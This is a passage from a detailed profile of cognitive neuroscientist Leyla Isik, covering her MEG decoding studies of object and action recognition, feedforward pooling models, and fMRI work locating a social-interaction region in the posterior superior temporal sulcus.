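# Leyla Isik: from computational vision at MIT to social perception at Johns Hopkins

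## Career, collaborators and present role

Leyla Isik is a cognitive neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. She studies how people recognise, by sight, what others are doing and how they are interacting. She first studied the timing of object and action recognition in the brain, then the brain regions that respond when someone watches other people interact. She now also studies whether AI vision models judge actions and interactions as human viewers do.

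Isik has worked on the same puzzle throughout her career. Someone who glances at a couple in a café forms an impression within a fraction of a second of whether the two are together, what they are doing and whether they are getting on. In *Leyla Isik, PHD*, a profile on the website of Kavli JHU, a neuroscience institute at the university, Isik's stated aim is to explain how humans extract all this so quickly and easily, when it is extremely hard even for state-of-the-art computer vision. That comparison now needs some qualification because her own lab has narrowed the gap. In *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, Garcia and Isik (2025) trained video models on people's judgements and brought them much closer to human viewers.

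### Training at MIT and Harvard

Isik studied biomedical engineering as an undergraduate at Johns Hopkins. She then completed a doctorate in the Computational and Systems Biology Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2015, with Tomaso Poggio as her adviser. Poggio's group builds mathematical and computer models of vision, mainly layered models in which each layer processes the output of the one before. Isik's thesis, *The dynamics of invariant object and action recognition in the human visual system*, combined this kind of modeling with measurements of human brain activity. In one chapter, she examines a rule by which a layered model could learn that different views belong to the same object, based on which views follow one another in time. In two others, she measures how long the brains of human volunteers take to recognize objects and actions. She then shows that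 a single layered model can account for both sets of timings.

Isik did her postdoctoral work at MIT and Harvard Medical School under Nancy Kanwisher and Gabriel Kreiman. Kommers's podcast page, *Leyla Isik on Combining the Rigorous with the Realistic*, mistakenly lists Kanwisher as a doctoral adviser alongside Poggio. MIT's record of the thesis lists only Poggio, and Isik's own note on the Kanwisher Lab's *Alumni* page describes her work with Kanwisher and Kreiman as postdoctoral.

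Isik did her postdoctoral work at the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), where neuroscientists, cognitive scientists and computer scientists from MIT and Harvard studied intelligence in brains and machines. The centre was active by the year of her doctorate, since CBMM's *Nancy Kanwisher* lists a conference paper from 2015. Poggio worked there too. *A fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system* (Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio, 2016), on the same subject as the thesis chapter on actions, gives the centre as the address of all three authors. Isik therefore changed supervisors but stayed in the research community where she had trained.

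The equipment did change. Kanwisher's laboratory uses functional MRI (fMRI), which images changes in blood oxygen, to find brain regions with highly specialised functions, such as perceiving faces, places or bodies. According to CBMM, a short scan is enough to find each of these regions in essentially every normal subject. An experimenter can therefore locate a region in each volunteer separately and then test what else it responds to. During this period, Isik identified a region in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove on the side of the brain, that responds selectively when people watch others interact.

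Kreiman's laboratory, at Boston Children's Hospital, combines behavioural measurements, invasive recordings in the human brain and computational models, mostly to study visual recognition, learning and memory, according to Harvard Medical School's *Gabriel Kreiman*. Isik's 2018 article in *NeuroImage*, on using invasive recordings to decode visual information in films, reflects that part of her training.

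Isik moved to Johns Hopkins around the start of 2019. On 15 January 2019 she advertised for a coordinator to work in her laboratory and Michael Bonner's there (Isik, 2019, *JHU Cognitive Science lab manager position*). She posted the advertisement from an MIT address but gave a Johns Hopkins address for enquiries, which suggests that she was in the middle of the move.

### The laboratory at Johns Hopkins

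Isik leads the Computational Cognitive Neuroscience Lab in the Department of Cognitive Science. As of September 2026, Kavli JHU listed her as Clare Boothe Luce Assistant Professor, a post she already held in early 2023. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Leyla Isik, PhD* also lists a joint appointment in neuroscience at the medical school. On the recent paper with Garcia, she gives an additional affiliation with Biomedical Engineering, the subject of her first degree.

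Bonner has been a close collaborator from the beginning. The two laboratories advertised for a shared coordinator in 2019 and have shared students and papers since. In an interview with OneNeuro (2026), a neuroscience initiative at the university, Bonner described scanning healthy adults while they look at things and building models of how neurons turn sensory input into high-level representations. Isik uses much the same methods, along with behavioural experiments and recordings from inside the brain. Her work differs mainly in its subject, which is people and their interactions.

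Emalie McMahon completed her doctorate in 2024, advised jointly by Isik and Bonner. According to her *cv*, in 2025 she received the Glushko Dissertation Award, a prize in cognitive science, and joined Kanwisher's laboratory at MIT as a postdoctoral fellow. Isik had also worked in that laboratory. Kathy Garcia, a doctoral student, led a comparison of more than 350 image, video and language models with human viewers, which she published in 2025 with McMahon, Colin Conwell, Bonner and Isik. Garcia writes in *Kathy Garcia* that her wider aim is to find biologically plausible models of how people perceive moving, social scenes.

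Manasi Malik studies the link between visual perception and theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, want and intend. In May 2026, she and her Johns Hopkins co-authors Minjae Kim, Tianmin Shu, Shari Liu and Isik presented a poster on this, *Both visual and theory-of-mind computations explain unique variance in the social brain*. In *About Me*, Qin, a research coordinator in the group, describes related work on what information a model needs to judge social scenes as people do, including three-dimensional information and information about relations between people.

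Neurotree, a database of academic family trees, lists more of her co-authors on its *Leyla Isik* page. Katharina Dobs, Anna Mynick and Dimitrios Pantazis wrote papers with her and Kanwisher on the speed of face perception and of social perception. Diana Dima, Tomita and Honey worked with her on a 2022 paper about the features people use to compare actions. A computer-science bibliography under the name *Leyla Isik* mixes the vision papers with several on finite fields and cryptography, including "Carlitz rank and index of permutation polynomials" (2018) and "On the index of the Diffie-Hellman mapping" (2022). The mathematics papers are almost certainly by a namesake, since nothing else in her career touches that field.

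Isik has had awards and funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation and Google. The best documented is an NIH research grant that runs from March 2023 to January 2028 and was worth $624,461 in the 2024 fiscal year. Isik's central hypothesis, as described in the NIH RePORTER entry *The neural computations underlying human social interaction recognition*, is that the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS), the rear part of the groove mentioned above, links what a viewer sees of an interaction to what the viewer understands by it. Her group proposed to use fMRI to test whether social information builds up in steps along the side of the brain, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp, to test the order in which regions take part.

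The last part of the plan compares the recordings with two kinds of computer model. Bottom-up models recognise patterns in the image, while top-down models use a model of how people's goals produce their behaviour to infer the goals that best explain the scene. Isik expected people to detect an interaction and judge whether it is cooperative or competitive early, through bottom-up processing, and to make other social judgements later. She also gave a clinical reason for the project, which is that people with autism characteristically perceive social interactions differently.

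In May 2025 Isik received the Elsevier/VSS Young Investigator Award, which the Vision Sciences Society gives to an early-career vision scientist for outstanding contributions to the field. The selection committee gives most weight to significance, originality and likely long-range impact. In its citation, *2025 Elsevier/VSS Young Investigator Award* (2025), the society credited her with showing that people recognise social interactions through step-by-step visual processing, much as they recognise objects and scenes, but also rely on movement and on relations between people. In the abstract of her award talk, Isik concluded that researchers should study the perception of social interactions with the computational tools they already apply to objects and scenes.

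### Invariance and the visual pathways

Most of those tools were developed around the problem of *invariance*, the ability to recognise the same object or action despite changes in size, position, viewpoint or actor. Two photographs of the same cup taken from different distances may have almost no matching pixels, while photographs of a cup and a bowl taken from the same spot may look much alike. Let *x* be an image, *T* a change such as a shift to the left, and *f*(*x*) the response of a visual system to the image. The response is invariant to the change if *f*(*Tx*) ≈ *f*(*x*). A system that responded identically to everything would meet this condition, so a useful one must also respond differently to cups and bowls, which is hard to combine with invariance.

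A change in viewing angle is harder to discount than a shift or a change of size, which only moves or stretches the same picture. When a walking person turns from front view to side view, one arm may vanish behind the body and a profile replaces the face, so simply stretching the old picture does not produce the new one. Actions add a further complication, because people walk differently and a viewer may see the movement at any point in the stride.

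Neuroscientists attribute object recognition largely to the *ventral stream*, a chain of areas that runs from the back of the brain along its underside towards the temples. Cells early in the chain respond to simple features, such as edges, at particular places in view, while later cells respond to complex shapes and objects and keep responding when these change position or size. Layered models of the kind Poggio's group builds imitate this arrangement. They are *feedforward* if signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones.

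Textbooks usually pair the ventral stream with a dorsal stream, which runs along the top of the brain and handles location and the guidance of movement. Isik's work at Johns Hopkins concerns a more recently proposed pathway along the side of the brain, for moving and social scenes. She calls it the lateral visual pathway in the award abstract and the "third visual pathway" in the grant.

### Recording methods

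No single instrument shows both where and when the brain does this work, so Isik's training under three mentors matters to the results. Her experiments use three main recording methods.

| Method | What it records | What it gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Magnetic fields outside the head, from currents in many neurons active together | Timing to the millisecond, with signals from across the brain | Location: different patterns of activity inside the head can produce nearly the same field outside it |
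| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity | Location to within millimetres, across the whole brain | Timing: the blood takes seconds to respond |
| Intracranial recording | Electrical activity at electrodes in or on the brain | Precise timing and precise location together | Coverage: electrodes sit only where a patient's treatment requires them |

In her thesis, Isik argued for MEG because researchers needed fast data from the whole brain to study visual recognition step by step. Most earlier studies had used either electrodes, which sample little of the brain, or fMRI, which is too slow to separate steps that follow one another within a tenth of a second. With MEG, however, she could say little about where each step happened, a question that Kanwisher's methods later helped her study. The NIH project tries to capture both timing and location by combining EEG,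 which is as fast as MEG, with fMRI.

### Decoding

Researchers can interpret such recordings through *neural decoding*, which means training a classifier, a program that sorts data into categories, to identify from brain activity alone what a person was seeing. In Isik and colleagues' study of actions, volunteers watched short clips of people running, walking, jumping, eating and drinking while 306 sensors around the head took a thousand readings a second. The researchers averaged each sensor's signal over a 100-millisecond window, moved the window forward in 10-millisecond steps, and repeated the analysis at each step.

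At a given step they trained the classifier on four-fifths of the data, keeping only the sensors whose signals differed reliably between actions. Training amounted to computing an average pattern across sensors for each action: *m*(run), *m*(walk) and so on. They then took a pattern *x* from the remaining fifth and gave it the label of the average it most resembled:

predicted action = the action *a* for which the correlation between *x* and *m*(*a*) is highest.

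With five actions, guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. To see how far the classifier might exceed that by chance, the researchers shuffled the action labels and repeated the analysis 100 times. They defined the onset, the earliest time at which information about the action was detectable, as the first moment when accuracy with the correct labels was significantly higher than with shuffled ones (*p* < 0.05).

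They deliberately chose a simple classifier. A very powerful one might identify the action from raw visual detail on its own, and we would then learn more about the program than about the brain. Even with a simple classifier, successful decoding shows only that the information is present in the signal, not whether the brain uses it. Failure is even weaker evidence, since the activity may be too faint or too scattered for sensors outside the head to detect. The onset times are also less precise than the instrument allows, because the analysis uses 100-millisecond windows. A reported onset of 200 milliseconds is based on readings taken between 150 and 250 milliseconds.

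The same procedure can test for invariance with one change. The researchers train the classifier on brain activity from people watching actions filmed from the front, then test it on activity from the same people watching the actions from the side. If it still distinguishes running from walking, the brain's response to running must have something in common across the two views. Comparing when this decoding first succeeds with when decoding from a single view does shows whether the brain identifies an action first and discounts the viewpoint afterwards, or does both at once.

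## How quickly the brain recognises objects and actions

In her doctoral research with Poggio, Isik compared onset times in this way, first for objects and then for actions. She described the method for newcomers in a July 2015 lecture, *Using neural decoding to study object and action recognition* (Isik, 2016). For the object experiments she used the same kind of correlation classifier as in the action study, but averaged each sensor's signal over 5 milliseconds instead of 100.

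Suppose, as an invented example with three sensors, that the average pattern is (2, 0, 1) for "run" and (0, 2, 1) for "eat", and a new trial gives (3, 1, 1). Correlation compares how lists vary around their own averages, so we first subtract each list's average from its entries. That leaves (1, −1, 0) for "run", (−1, 1, 0) for "eat" and (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) for the new trial. We then multiply the new trial's entries by the matching entries for each category and add the results, which gives 2 for "run" and −2 for "eat". Dividing each sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, √2 × √(8/3) ≈ 2.31, gives correlations of about 0.87 and −0.87, so the classifier outputs "run". Doubling every reading in the new trial would not change the result, because correlation depends only on the pattern across sensors.

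### Objects

Few researchers had tried decoding MEG data, so Isik first checked that it worked. A volunteer looked at 25 scenes, five each of beaches, cities, forests, highways and mountains, for 50 milliseconds each. The volunteer's only task was to report the colour of a cross in the middle of the screen. From about 60 milliseconds after a scene appeared, the classifier identified it more often than the 4 per cent expected by chance, and its accuracy reached about 40 per cent. Accuracy changed over time in a similar way for black letters and greyscale objects.

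This early success needs very little recognition, because a hand and a bowling ball have different outlines, and the first visual area of the cortex, which responds to edges, could distinguish them. To test for invariance, Isik showed eight volunteers six roughly round objects, including a basketball and a bowling ball, at three heights on the screen and in three sizes (2, 4 and 6 degrees of visual angle). She then trained the classifier on, say, objects in the lower half of the screen and tested it on objects in the centre. With six objects, chance accuracy was about 17 per cent.

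Isik, Meyers and colleagues (2014) reported in *The dynamics of invariant object recognition in the human visual system* that object identity could be decoded from 60 milliseconds after an image appeared, but that size-invariant information emerged at around 125 milliseconds and position-invariant information at around 150. Invariance to smaller changes emerged earlier. For example, a classifier trained on the largest objects succeeded sooner on the middle size than on the smallest. The first signs of invariance, for the easiest comparisons, appeared at roughly 80 to 100 milliseconds. These times fit recordings from macaque monkeys, in which signals reach the first visual area at about 60 milliseconds and the inferior temporal cortex, near the end of the ventral stream, at about 100.

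Isik also trained a classifier on data from one moment and tested it on data from others. It failed when the moments were more than about 50 milliseconds apart, although classifiers trained separately for each moment kept working for about 400 milliseconds. The brain therefore held information about the object throughout that period, but in a form that kept changing.

Onset times are hard to compare, as Isik said in the lecture when a listener asked about a later experiment. If accuracy is lower overall, the curve climbs more slowly and crosses the threshold for significance later, even if the underlying signal starts at the same time. The same problem applies to the object results. Comparisons between the two largest sizes had the earliest onsets and also much higher accuracy than the rest, so some of the apparent delay for larger changes may come from a weaker signal.

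Recordings from single cells in monkeys partly support the staging. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, between 80 and 110 milliseconds, cells in the inferior temporal cortex coped better with large changes of size and position than with large rotations or changes of view. For small changes, all four kinds of invariance peaked at almost the same time. The size result is less clear, because *Dynamics of 3D view invariance in monkey inferotemporal cortex* reported that information about an object's size and size-invariant information about its identity followed similar time courses in 59 cells. However, those cells were all in one late area, while the stages Isik proposed run across several. The general order looks sound, but the exact delays depend on the objects and on how well the sensors picked up the signal.

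### Actions

Isik turned to actions because she wanted material closer to everyday vision. The video collections computer scientists used did not suit her, because some consisted of uncontrolled YouTube clips and others showed people so far from the camera that different walkers looked much the same. She and her labmate Andrea Tacchetti therefore filmed their own, with five people performing each of five actions at five angles, from the front round to the back.

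All the actors performed on a treadmill to stay in the frame, and the researchers turned the treadmill instead of the camera to keep the background the same. Everyone held an apple and a water bottle throughout, so that a classifier couldn't recognise drinking from the bottle alone. The researchers cut the film into 3,250 two-second clips that began at random points in the movement, so a clip of a jump might start in mid-air.

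Isik, Tacchetti and Poggio reported in a 2016 memo from the MIT centre, *Fast, invariant representation for human action in the visual system*, that they could decode the action about 200 milliseconds into the clip, after about six frames. The timing was the same when they trained the classifier on four actors and tested it on the fifth, or trained it on four views and tested it on the remaining one. Isik suspected that training on four views might make the fifth too easy, since the classifier could fill in the gap between neighbouring views. The researchers therefore trained it on the front view alone and tested it on the side view, and vice versa, with eight volunteers. She expected a delay, as with objects, but found none.

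Isik's explanation was that even the easy condition with actions is hard. In the simplest object test, the picture and its position stayed the same, so edges were enough to identify it. In the simplest action test, the classifier had to group clips of five different people at random points in their stride. Isik suggested that the processing that does this also handles a change of view. This is plausible, but it weakens the contrast between objects and actions, because the action experiment had no equivalent of recognising one unchanged picture at 60 milliseconds. The brain may well distinguish one clip from another much earlier than 200 milliseconds.

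Isik and colleagues later repeated the analysis with ten volunteers per experiment and a different test of significance. In their August 2017 manuscript they gave these onset times:

| Test | Same view | Other view |
|---|---|---|
| Full videos, averaged over 100 ms | 250 ms | 230 ms |
| Full videos, averaged over 10 ms | 210 ms | 250 ms |
| Running against drinking | 230 ms | 210 ms |
| Running against walking | 370 ms | 320 ms |
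| Still frames | 410 ms | 510 ms |
| Moving dots | 210 ms | 300 ms |

With full videos, the difference between the two views was not statistically significant with either the long windows (*p* = 0.13) or the short ones (*p* = 0.62). But with the short windows, the time for the unfamiliar view was 40 milliseconds later, and the uncertainty around each time is tens of milliseconds wide, so the analysis could have missed a modest delay. Isik and colleagues wrote in the published article's abstract that they were "unable to detect a difference", which is more accurate than the manuscript's statement that there was none.

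The figure of about 200 milliseconds also applies mainly to easy distinctions. The classifier separated running from drinking, which use different parts of the body, at 230 milliseconds. It did not separate running from walking in the same view until 370 milliseconds, and it never reliably separated eating from drinking when those were the only two choices. All five actions were also highly familiar, so the experiment could not show how fast people recognise a new one. In *The spatiotemporal neural dynamics of action-related features underlying action recognition*, Zimmermann and Lingnau (2025) have since used EEG and still images of 27 everyday actions to examine the order in which different features of an action emerge.

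The last two rows of the table come from experiments on form and movement. One group of volunteers saw a single clear frame from each video, and another saw only moving dots that marked the actors' heads and joints. People could still name most of the actions, though in the memo their accuracy fell from 92 per cent with full videos to 76 per cent with still frames and 78 per cent with dots. Decoding across views declined more, and with still frames it was not reliably above chance in either condition. Isik and colleagues concluded that the brain needs both form and movement to produce a fast, invariant response.

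Some of the 90-millisecond delay for the other view of the dot figures may reflect an easier baseline rather than the missing information about form. The researchers made the dot figures from only one actor, with one clip for each action and view. The classifier in the same-view condition therefore trained and tested on responses to identical clips, much as in the simplest object test, and the delay resembles those found with objects.

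The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that the classifier was picking up eye movements. The volunteers' gaze did not differ between actions until more than 600 milliseconds into the video, and the same classifier could not identify the action from eye position.

### Pooling across viewpoints

Isik and Tacchetti then built a model that could recognise actions as quickly and flexibly as the recordings suggested the brain does. They extended HMAX, the Poggio group's model of object recognition, to video, as described in CBMM's *Invariant representations for action recognition in the human visual system*. HMAX is a feedforward hierarchical model that alternates two operations. *Template matching* measures how closely part of the input resembles a stored pattern, and *pooling* keeps only the best match from a group. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual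 cortex that appear to work similarly. Some respond to an edge at one place, and others to the same edge anywhere in a small region.

The action model has four layers:

1. Each unit in the first layer compares a small block of video, 7 to 11 pixels wide and 3 to 5 frames long, with a template of a moving bar. It multiplies the two point by point and adds up the results.
2. Each unit in the second layer takes the highest score from a group of neighbours, so it responds to the bar anywhere in a small area.
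3. The third layer compares the output with 512 larger templates, which the researchers sampled at random from other videos. One might contain the torso of someone running.
4. Each unit in the fourth layer takes the highest score for a group of templates across all positions and sizes. It registers that the torso was there but discards where.

The new step was in the choice of groups for the fourth layer. The researchers put together templates of the same actor performing the same action from all five views. The response of a unit with a group of templates *G* is then

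response = the maximum, over every template *w* in *G* and every position *p*, of *w* · *x*(*p*),

where *x*(*p*) is the piece of input at position *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit pools a front view and a side view of a runner's torso. A clip of running from the front scores 0.9 on the first template and 0.2 on the second, and a clip from the side scores 0.2 and 0.9. The unit responds with 0.9 both times, so the change of view has dropped out. A unit that pooled running from the front with eating from the side would also respond with 0.9 to two different clips, but they would show different actions.

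The control model had the same templates but grouped them at random. Isik and colleagues trained a classifier on each model's output for four actors and tested it on the fifth. When the view stayed the same, the classifier was right 82 per cent of the time with templates grouped by action and 79 per cent with random groups. When the view changed, accuracy fell to 49 per cent and 36 per cent respectively, against a chance level of 20 per cent. Grouping by action therefore helped most when the view changed, but accuracy was still far lower than on a familiar view.

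The comparison is less demanding than it may look. Isik's statement in the lecture that the model had never seen anyone run from the second view is true only of the classifier's training. The templates came from videos of all five views. The researchers also used the action labels to group the templates, which gave the model much of the knowledge that a child would have to learn.

The published article on the MEG recordings does not include the model. Tacchetti, Isik and Poggio published it separately in *Invariant recognition drives neural representations of action sequences* (2017), which shows accuracies only in charts, so the figures of 49 and 36 per cent come from the memo. In that paper, structured groups again beat random ones when the view changed. A further model, which learned its templates by backpropagation, did better than either. Backpropagation is the standard method of training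 neural networks, and it repeatedly adjusts a network to reduce its errors on labelled examples.

That article also compared the models with the brain. For each pair among 50 videos, the researchers calculated how much the two videos differed in a model's output and in the MEG recordings, then checked whether the two sets of differences agreed. The model trained by backpropagation agreed best with the recordings, followed by the one with structured groups. Both agreed better than the five action labels alone did, so they had captured something about the brain's response beyond those labels. But nobody has established that the brain could carry out backpropagation, and the simpler pooling model is easier to relate to known cells.

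### Learning from successive images

The pooling model still has to be told which views belong together. Isik had worked on a possible solution earlier in her doctorate, for the thesis chapter on learning invariance. Bart and Hegdé (2013) explain the idea in their commentary on that work, *Exploiting temporal continuity of views to learn visual object invariance*. Whatever is in view now is probably what was in view a moment ago, even if it looks different. A visual system can therefore link images that follow one another and learn, without labels, that the front and side of a turning head belong to the same person. Researchers call this a *temporal association rule*.

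If a cup turned into a bowl every time it reached the left of the screen, the rule should wrongly link the two. Experimenters have disrupted invariance in this way both in people's judgements and in single cells. In *When invariance-learning goes wrong*, slides for a 2011 MIT course, the instructor asked students how many wrong links it would take to ruin position invariance in a layered model, and guessed that the models would withstand random errors. In *Learning and disrupting invariance in visual recognition with a temporal association rule*, Isik, Leibo and Poggio (2012) showed that the rule produces suitable invariance in such a model and reproduces the results of the disruption experiments. In her thesis, Isik concluded that the rule is very robust to the disturbances that occur during development. The rule could therefore plausibly produce the groups in the action model, although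 the researchers assigned those groups by hand.

### From timing to feedforward processing

Isik argued in the thesis that one feedforward model explains both sets of timings. For objects, each layer of the model tolerates larger changes than the one before, and the recordings show tolerance increasing over time. For actions, the model becomes tolerant to changes in viewpoint in the same layer as changes in position and size, and the recordings show no extra delay for a new view. In the 2016 memo, Isik and colleagues called the speed of the response "compelling evidence" that most of the computation is feedforward.

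The weak point is the step from times to layers, as a listener at the 2015 lecture noticed. Invariance increases over time in the recordings, but from layer to layer in the model. Isik agreed that early times correspond to early layers in a purely feedforward network, but not necessarily in other networks. The brain also has *recurrent* connections, which carry signals back to earlier areas or within the same area. A recurrent network could increase invariance by processing an image twice in the same layer, and in recordings made outside the head this might look the same as progress through a hierarchy.

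Isik defended the simple model as a place to start. She said many researchers think the earliest visual response is almost entirely feedforward, so it makes sense to see how much such a model can explain before adding recurrence, which is hard to measure in the brain and takes a lot of computation to model. She also said that the action model was "definitely not how the brain is working" in full, since it tests a single pooling mechanism. This is a reasonable research strategy, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the memo's. A feedforward model can reproduce the order of events, but other models may be able to as well.

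Feedback is harder to rule out for actions, because 200 milliseconds leaves time for signals to return to earlier visual areas. By August 2017 Isik and colleagues accepted that feedback and recurrent processing are likely after the first 100 milliseconds, and that testing their role would require recordings precise in both time and location. Tacchetti and colleagues added recurrence to their model and found that it improved neither recognition nor the model's match to brain activity. However, their main comparison used brain activity around 470 milliseconds, when feedback is very likely to be present, and they acknowledged that short, pre-cut clips might not require it.

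Later evidence from object recognition favours recurrence. MindBlog (2019) reprinted the abstract of a study comparing feedforward and recurrent networks with human brain activity during visual perception. Only the recurrent networks could account for how the activity changed over time across several visual areas. This makes it unlikely that a single forward pass explains everything the brain does with an image, even one of a simple object. It does not overturn Isik's onset times, which are measurements and do not depend on which model is right.

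In the lecture, Isik described action recognition as a gateway to the social questions that ultimately interested her. At the end she returned to a video of her labmates collecting food before a meeting. She said viewers see hungry graduate students, or people getting lunch before a talk, and try to work out their goals and feelings, rather than thinking "that's a person", "they're walking", "that's a sandwich". She wanted her next work to study how people understand scenes in this way.

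## Where the brain registers social interactions

In Kanwisher's laboratory, Isik used brain scans to investigate whether any part of the cortex responds specifically when someone watches two other people interact. Researchers already knew that the posterior superior temporal sulcus (pSTS) responds to moving bodies, moving faces, gaze and emotional expressions. Many had also seen it respond to cartoons of geometric shapes chasing or helping one another, but they usually attributed this to the shapes seeming alive or having goals. Two earlier experiments had compared pairs of people interacting with pairs acting separately, but the volunteers in both had to look for interactions, so the response might have come from spotting a target.

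### Five tests for a social interaction region

Isik, Koldewyn and colleagues (2017), in *Perceiving social interactions in the posterior superior temporal sulcus*, began with five signatures that they would expect of such a region:

1. It responds more to people interacting than to people acting independently.
2. It does so even when the pictures show little besides the interaction.
3. The response carries over to other kinds of picture and other tasks.
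4. A figure that merely seems alive, or has a goal, does not produce it.
5. The pattern of activity differs between kinds of interaction.

Fourteen adults watched pairs of point-light figures, the moving dots that Isik had also used in her work on actions. They had no other task. In some clips the figures interacted, and in others they acted independently. The researchers drew a white line between the independent figures to make them look unconnected.

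Isik and colleagues used three of the four scanning runs to find the region and the fourth to measure its response. Using the same data for both would have inflated the result, because they would have partly selected for noise. A group analysis of the three runs identified an area in the right pSTS. Within it, they selected for each person the 10 per cent of voxels (the small units of volume that a scanner measures) with the most reliable difference between the two kinds of clip. In the fourth run, these voxels responded about twice as strongly to interacting pairs as to independent ones (*p* = 0.0001), and the difference was in the same direction in all 14 people. Only six had a significant response near the same place on the left, so the researchers did not analyse that side further.

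The interaction clips and the independent clips came from different collections, and only the independent clips had a line down the middle, so the two conditions differed in more than the interaction. The researchers pointed out that MT, an area sensitive to visual motion and attention, responded equally to both conditions (*p* = 0.56). Motion and attention are therefore unlikely explanations, but other visual differences could still be responsible. A second experiment with completely different pictures addresses this problem better.

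### Helping, hindering and colliding

The same people watched 12-second films of simple shapes, in ten matched sets of four:

| Film | First six seconds | Last six seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Helping | One shape pursues a goal, such as climbing a hill, while another seems to watch | The second shape helps, for example by pushing the first uphill |
| Hindering | As above | The second shape gets in the way |
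| Lone agent | One shape pursues the same goal along the same path, with nobody else there | It succeeds or fails alone |
| Physical collision | Two shapes move and collide like billiard balls | The same |

The main comparison used the first six seconds, when the amount of movement was better matched. The region responded more to the helping and hindering films than to the collisions (*p* = 0.0001), even though the second shape had barely moved. It responded no more to the lone agent than to the collisions (*p* = 0.44), although viewers recruited online rated the lone agent as more goal-directed than the colliding shapes (3.22 out of 4, against 1.6).

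Comparing interacting shapes with a lone shape cannot show whether the region responds to an interaction or just to two living things on the screen. The point-light experiment can separate these possibilities because both of its conditions had two people. The result for goals is also less clear in the last six seconds, when the region responded slightly more to the lone agent than to the collisions. Isik and colleagues thought this might be a response to success or failure.

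For the fifth signature they trained a classifier on activity from nine matched pairs of helping and hindering films and tested it on the tenth pair. The two films in a pair looked more alike than two helping films from different pairs, so a classifier that relied on appearance would have done badly. It distinguished helping from hindering significantly more often than the chance rate of 50 per cent (*p* = 0.0001). It also succeeded in the temporoparietal junction (TPJ), a neighbouring region involved in working out what others think, and less strongly in a nearby part of the pSTS that responds to faces. It failed in MT. However, the participants rated how much they liked the blue shape after each film, which gave them a reason to judge its behaviour, so the experiment does not show whether the same information would appear in someone who was only watching.

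The main difficulty for the claim of a specialised area is that the neighbouring face region responds to some of the same films. With the point-light figures, the interaction region was more selective than the face region (*p* = 0.0015). With the shapes, both regions responded more to social films than to collisions, with no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.13). The face region did respond to the lone agent, which suggests that the two regions do different things, but the researchers did not report a direct comparison of those responses. The interaction region also responded weakly to faces and to stories about false beliefs. Isik and colleagues therefore described the interaction region as "a peak in the landscape" of overlapping social responses rather than a separate module with sharp boundaries.

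In *Neural responses to visually observed social interactions*, Walbrin, Downing and Koldewyn (2018) obtained similar results with different participants and clips. They located the region in one group of people using point-light figures, then tested it in another group using two moving circles. The two teams overlapped, since Koldewyn was a joint first author of the 2017 paper, but the agreement makes it much less likely that the results were an accident of one set of clips.

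### From dots to films

Dots and triangles leave out most of what people see when they watch others, including faces, clothes, rooms and objects. Isik was already working with richer material in Kreiman's laboratory. In *What is changing when* (2017, printed in *NeuroImage* in 2018), Isik, Singer and colleagues recorded from 1,284 electrodes in 15 patients with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to find the source of the patients' seizures. Eleven patients watched short cartoon clips many times, and four watched a full-length film once. The films included *Home Alone* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

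The researchers could detect a cut in the film within about 100 milliseconds using only activity in the ventral stream. They could also decode what had changed, such as whether a face was now on screen, from a single showing. The study did not examine social interactions, but it showed that a continuous film, with no blank screen between pictures and no repeats, still gives signals clear enough to decode.

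In 2021, Haemy Lee Masson and Isik analysed existing fMRI scans of people watching commercial films and tested how well labels for the content of each moment predicted activity across the brain. Scenes with interactions usually also have faces, voices and characters whose thoughts the viewer is following, so the researchers measured how much the presence of an interaction improved these predictions after accounting for those features. The superior temporal sulcus (STS) still responded to interactions, but the medial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that earlier film studies had linked to social interactions, did not respond robustly.

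Films also include dialogue, and the 2017 paper did not settle whether the region is purely visual. Small (2025) had 34 people watch an episode of the BBC series *Sherlock*, then used the point-light clips to locate their interaction regions and a separate test to locate the language regions of 25 of them. The two sets of voxels hardly overlapped, scoring 0.05 in the left hemisphere and 0.04 in the right on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical sets). Both kinds of region combined visual and linguistic signals, but to different extents. *High-level visual information underlies social and language processing in the STS* (Small, Lee Masson and colleagues, 2025) puts more weight on vision, as its title indicates.

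### The lateral visual pathway

While Isik was setting up her laboratory at Johns Hopkins, other researchers were fitting regions like this one into a larger scheme. In 2021 David Pitcher and Leslie Ungerleider proposed a third, or lateral, visual pathway running from early visual cortex through MT to the STS. They suggested that, like the ventral stream, it works in steps, from simple features at the back to social meaning further forward. Moritz Wurm and Alfonso Caramazza argued instead that much of the same cortex is specialised for recognising actions.

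McMahon, Bonner and Isik (2023), in *Hierarchical organization of social action features along the lateral visual pathway*, tested the idea of steps with 250 silent three-second videos of everyday activities. Every video contained exactly two people, because the number of people in a scene tends to vary with both its appearance and its social content. The researchers described each video by 32 numbers. An early layer of an image-recognition network and a model of visual motion supplied 23 of them. Human raters supplied the other nine:

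- the scene and objects: whether it was indoors, how large the space was, and whether anyone was using an object
- "social primitives", or visual cues to an interaction: how far apart the people were and how directly they faced each other
- the interaction: whether they were acting jointly and whether they were communicating
- emotion: how pleasant and how intense the action was

The researchers deliberately distinguished facing someone from interacting with them, because two strangers on a crowded train may stand face to face without interacting.

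Only four people took part, but each spent about eight hours in the scanner and saw every video at least nine times. For each voxel, the researchers used 200 videos to find the weights *b* that best predicted its response from the features *f*:

predicted response = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*₁ + *b*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*₃₂*f*₃₂

They then predicted responses to the other 50 videos and squared the correlation between prediction and measurement, which gives the share of variance explained, *r*². To isolate one feature, they repeated the procedure without it:

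unique variance for communication = *r*² with all features − *r*² with all features except communication

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all the features together explain 0.15 of the variance in a voxel's response, and that leaving out communication reduces this to 0.11. Communication then explains 0.04 that no other feature can. The test is strict because variance shared by two features counts for neither, as can happen when people who communicate also tend to face each other. A region with a low score for a feature may therefore still respond to it.

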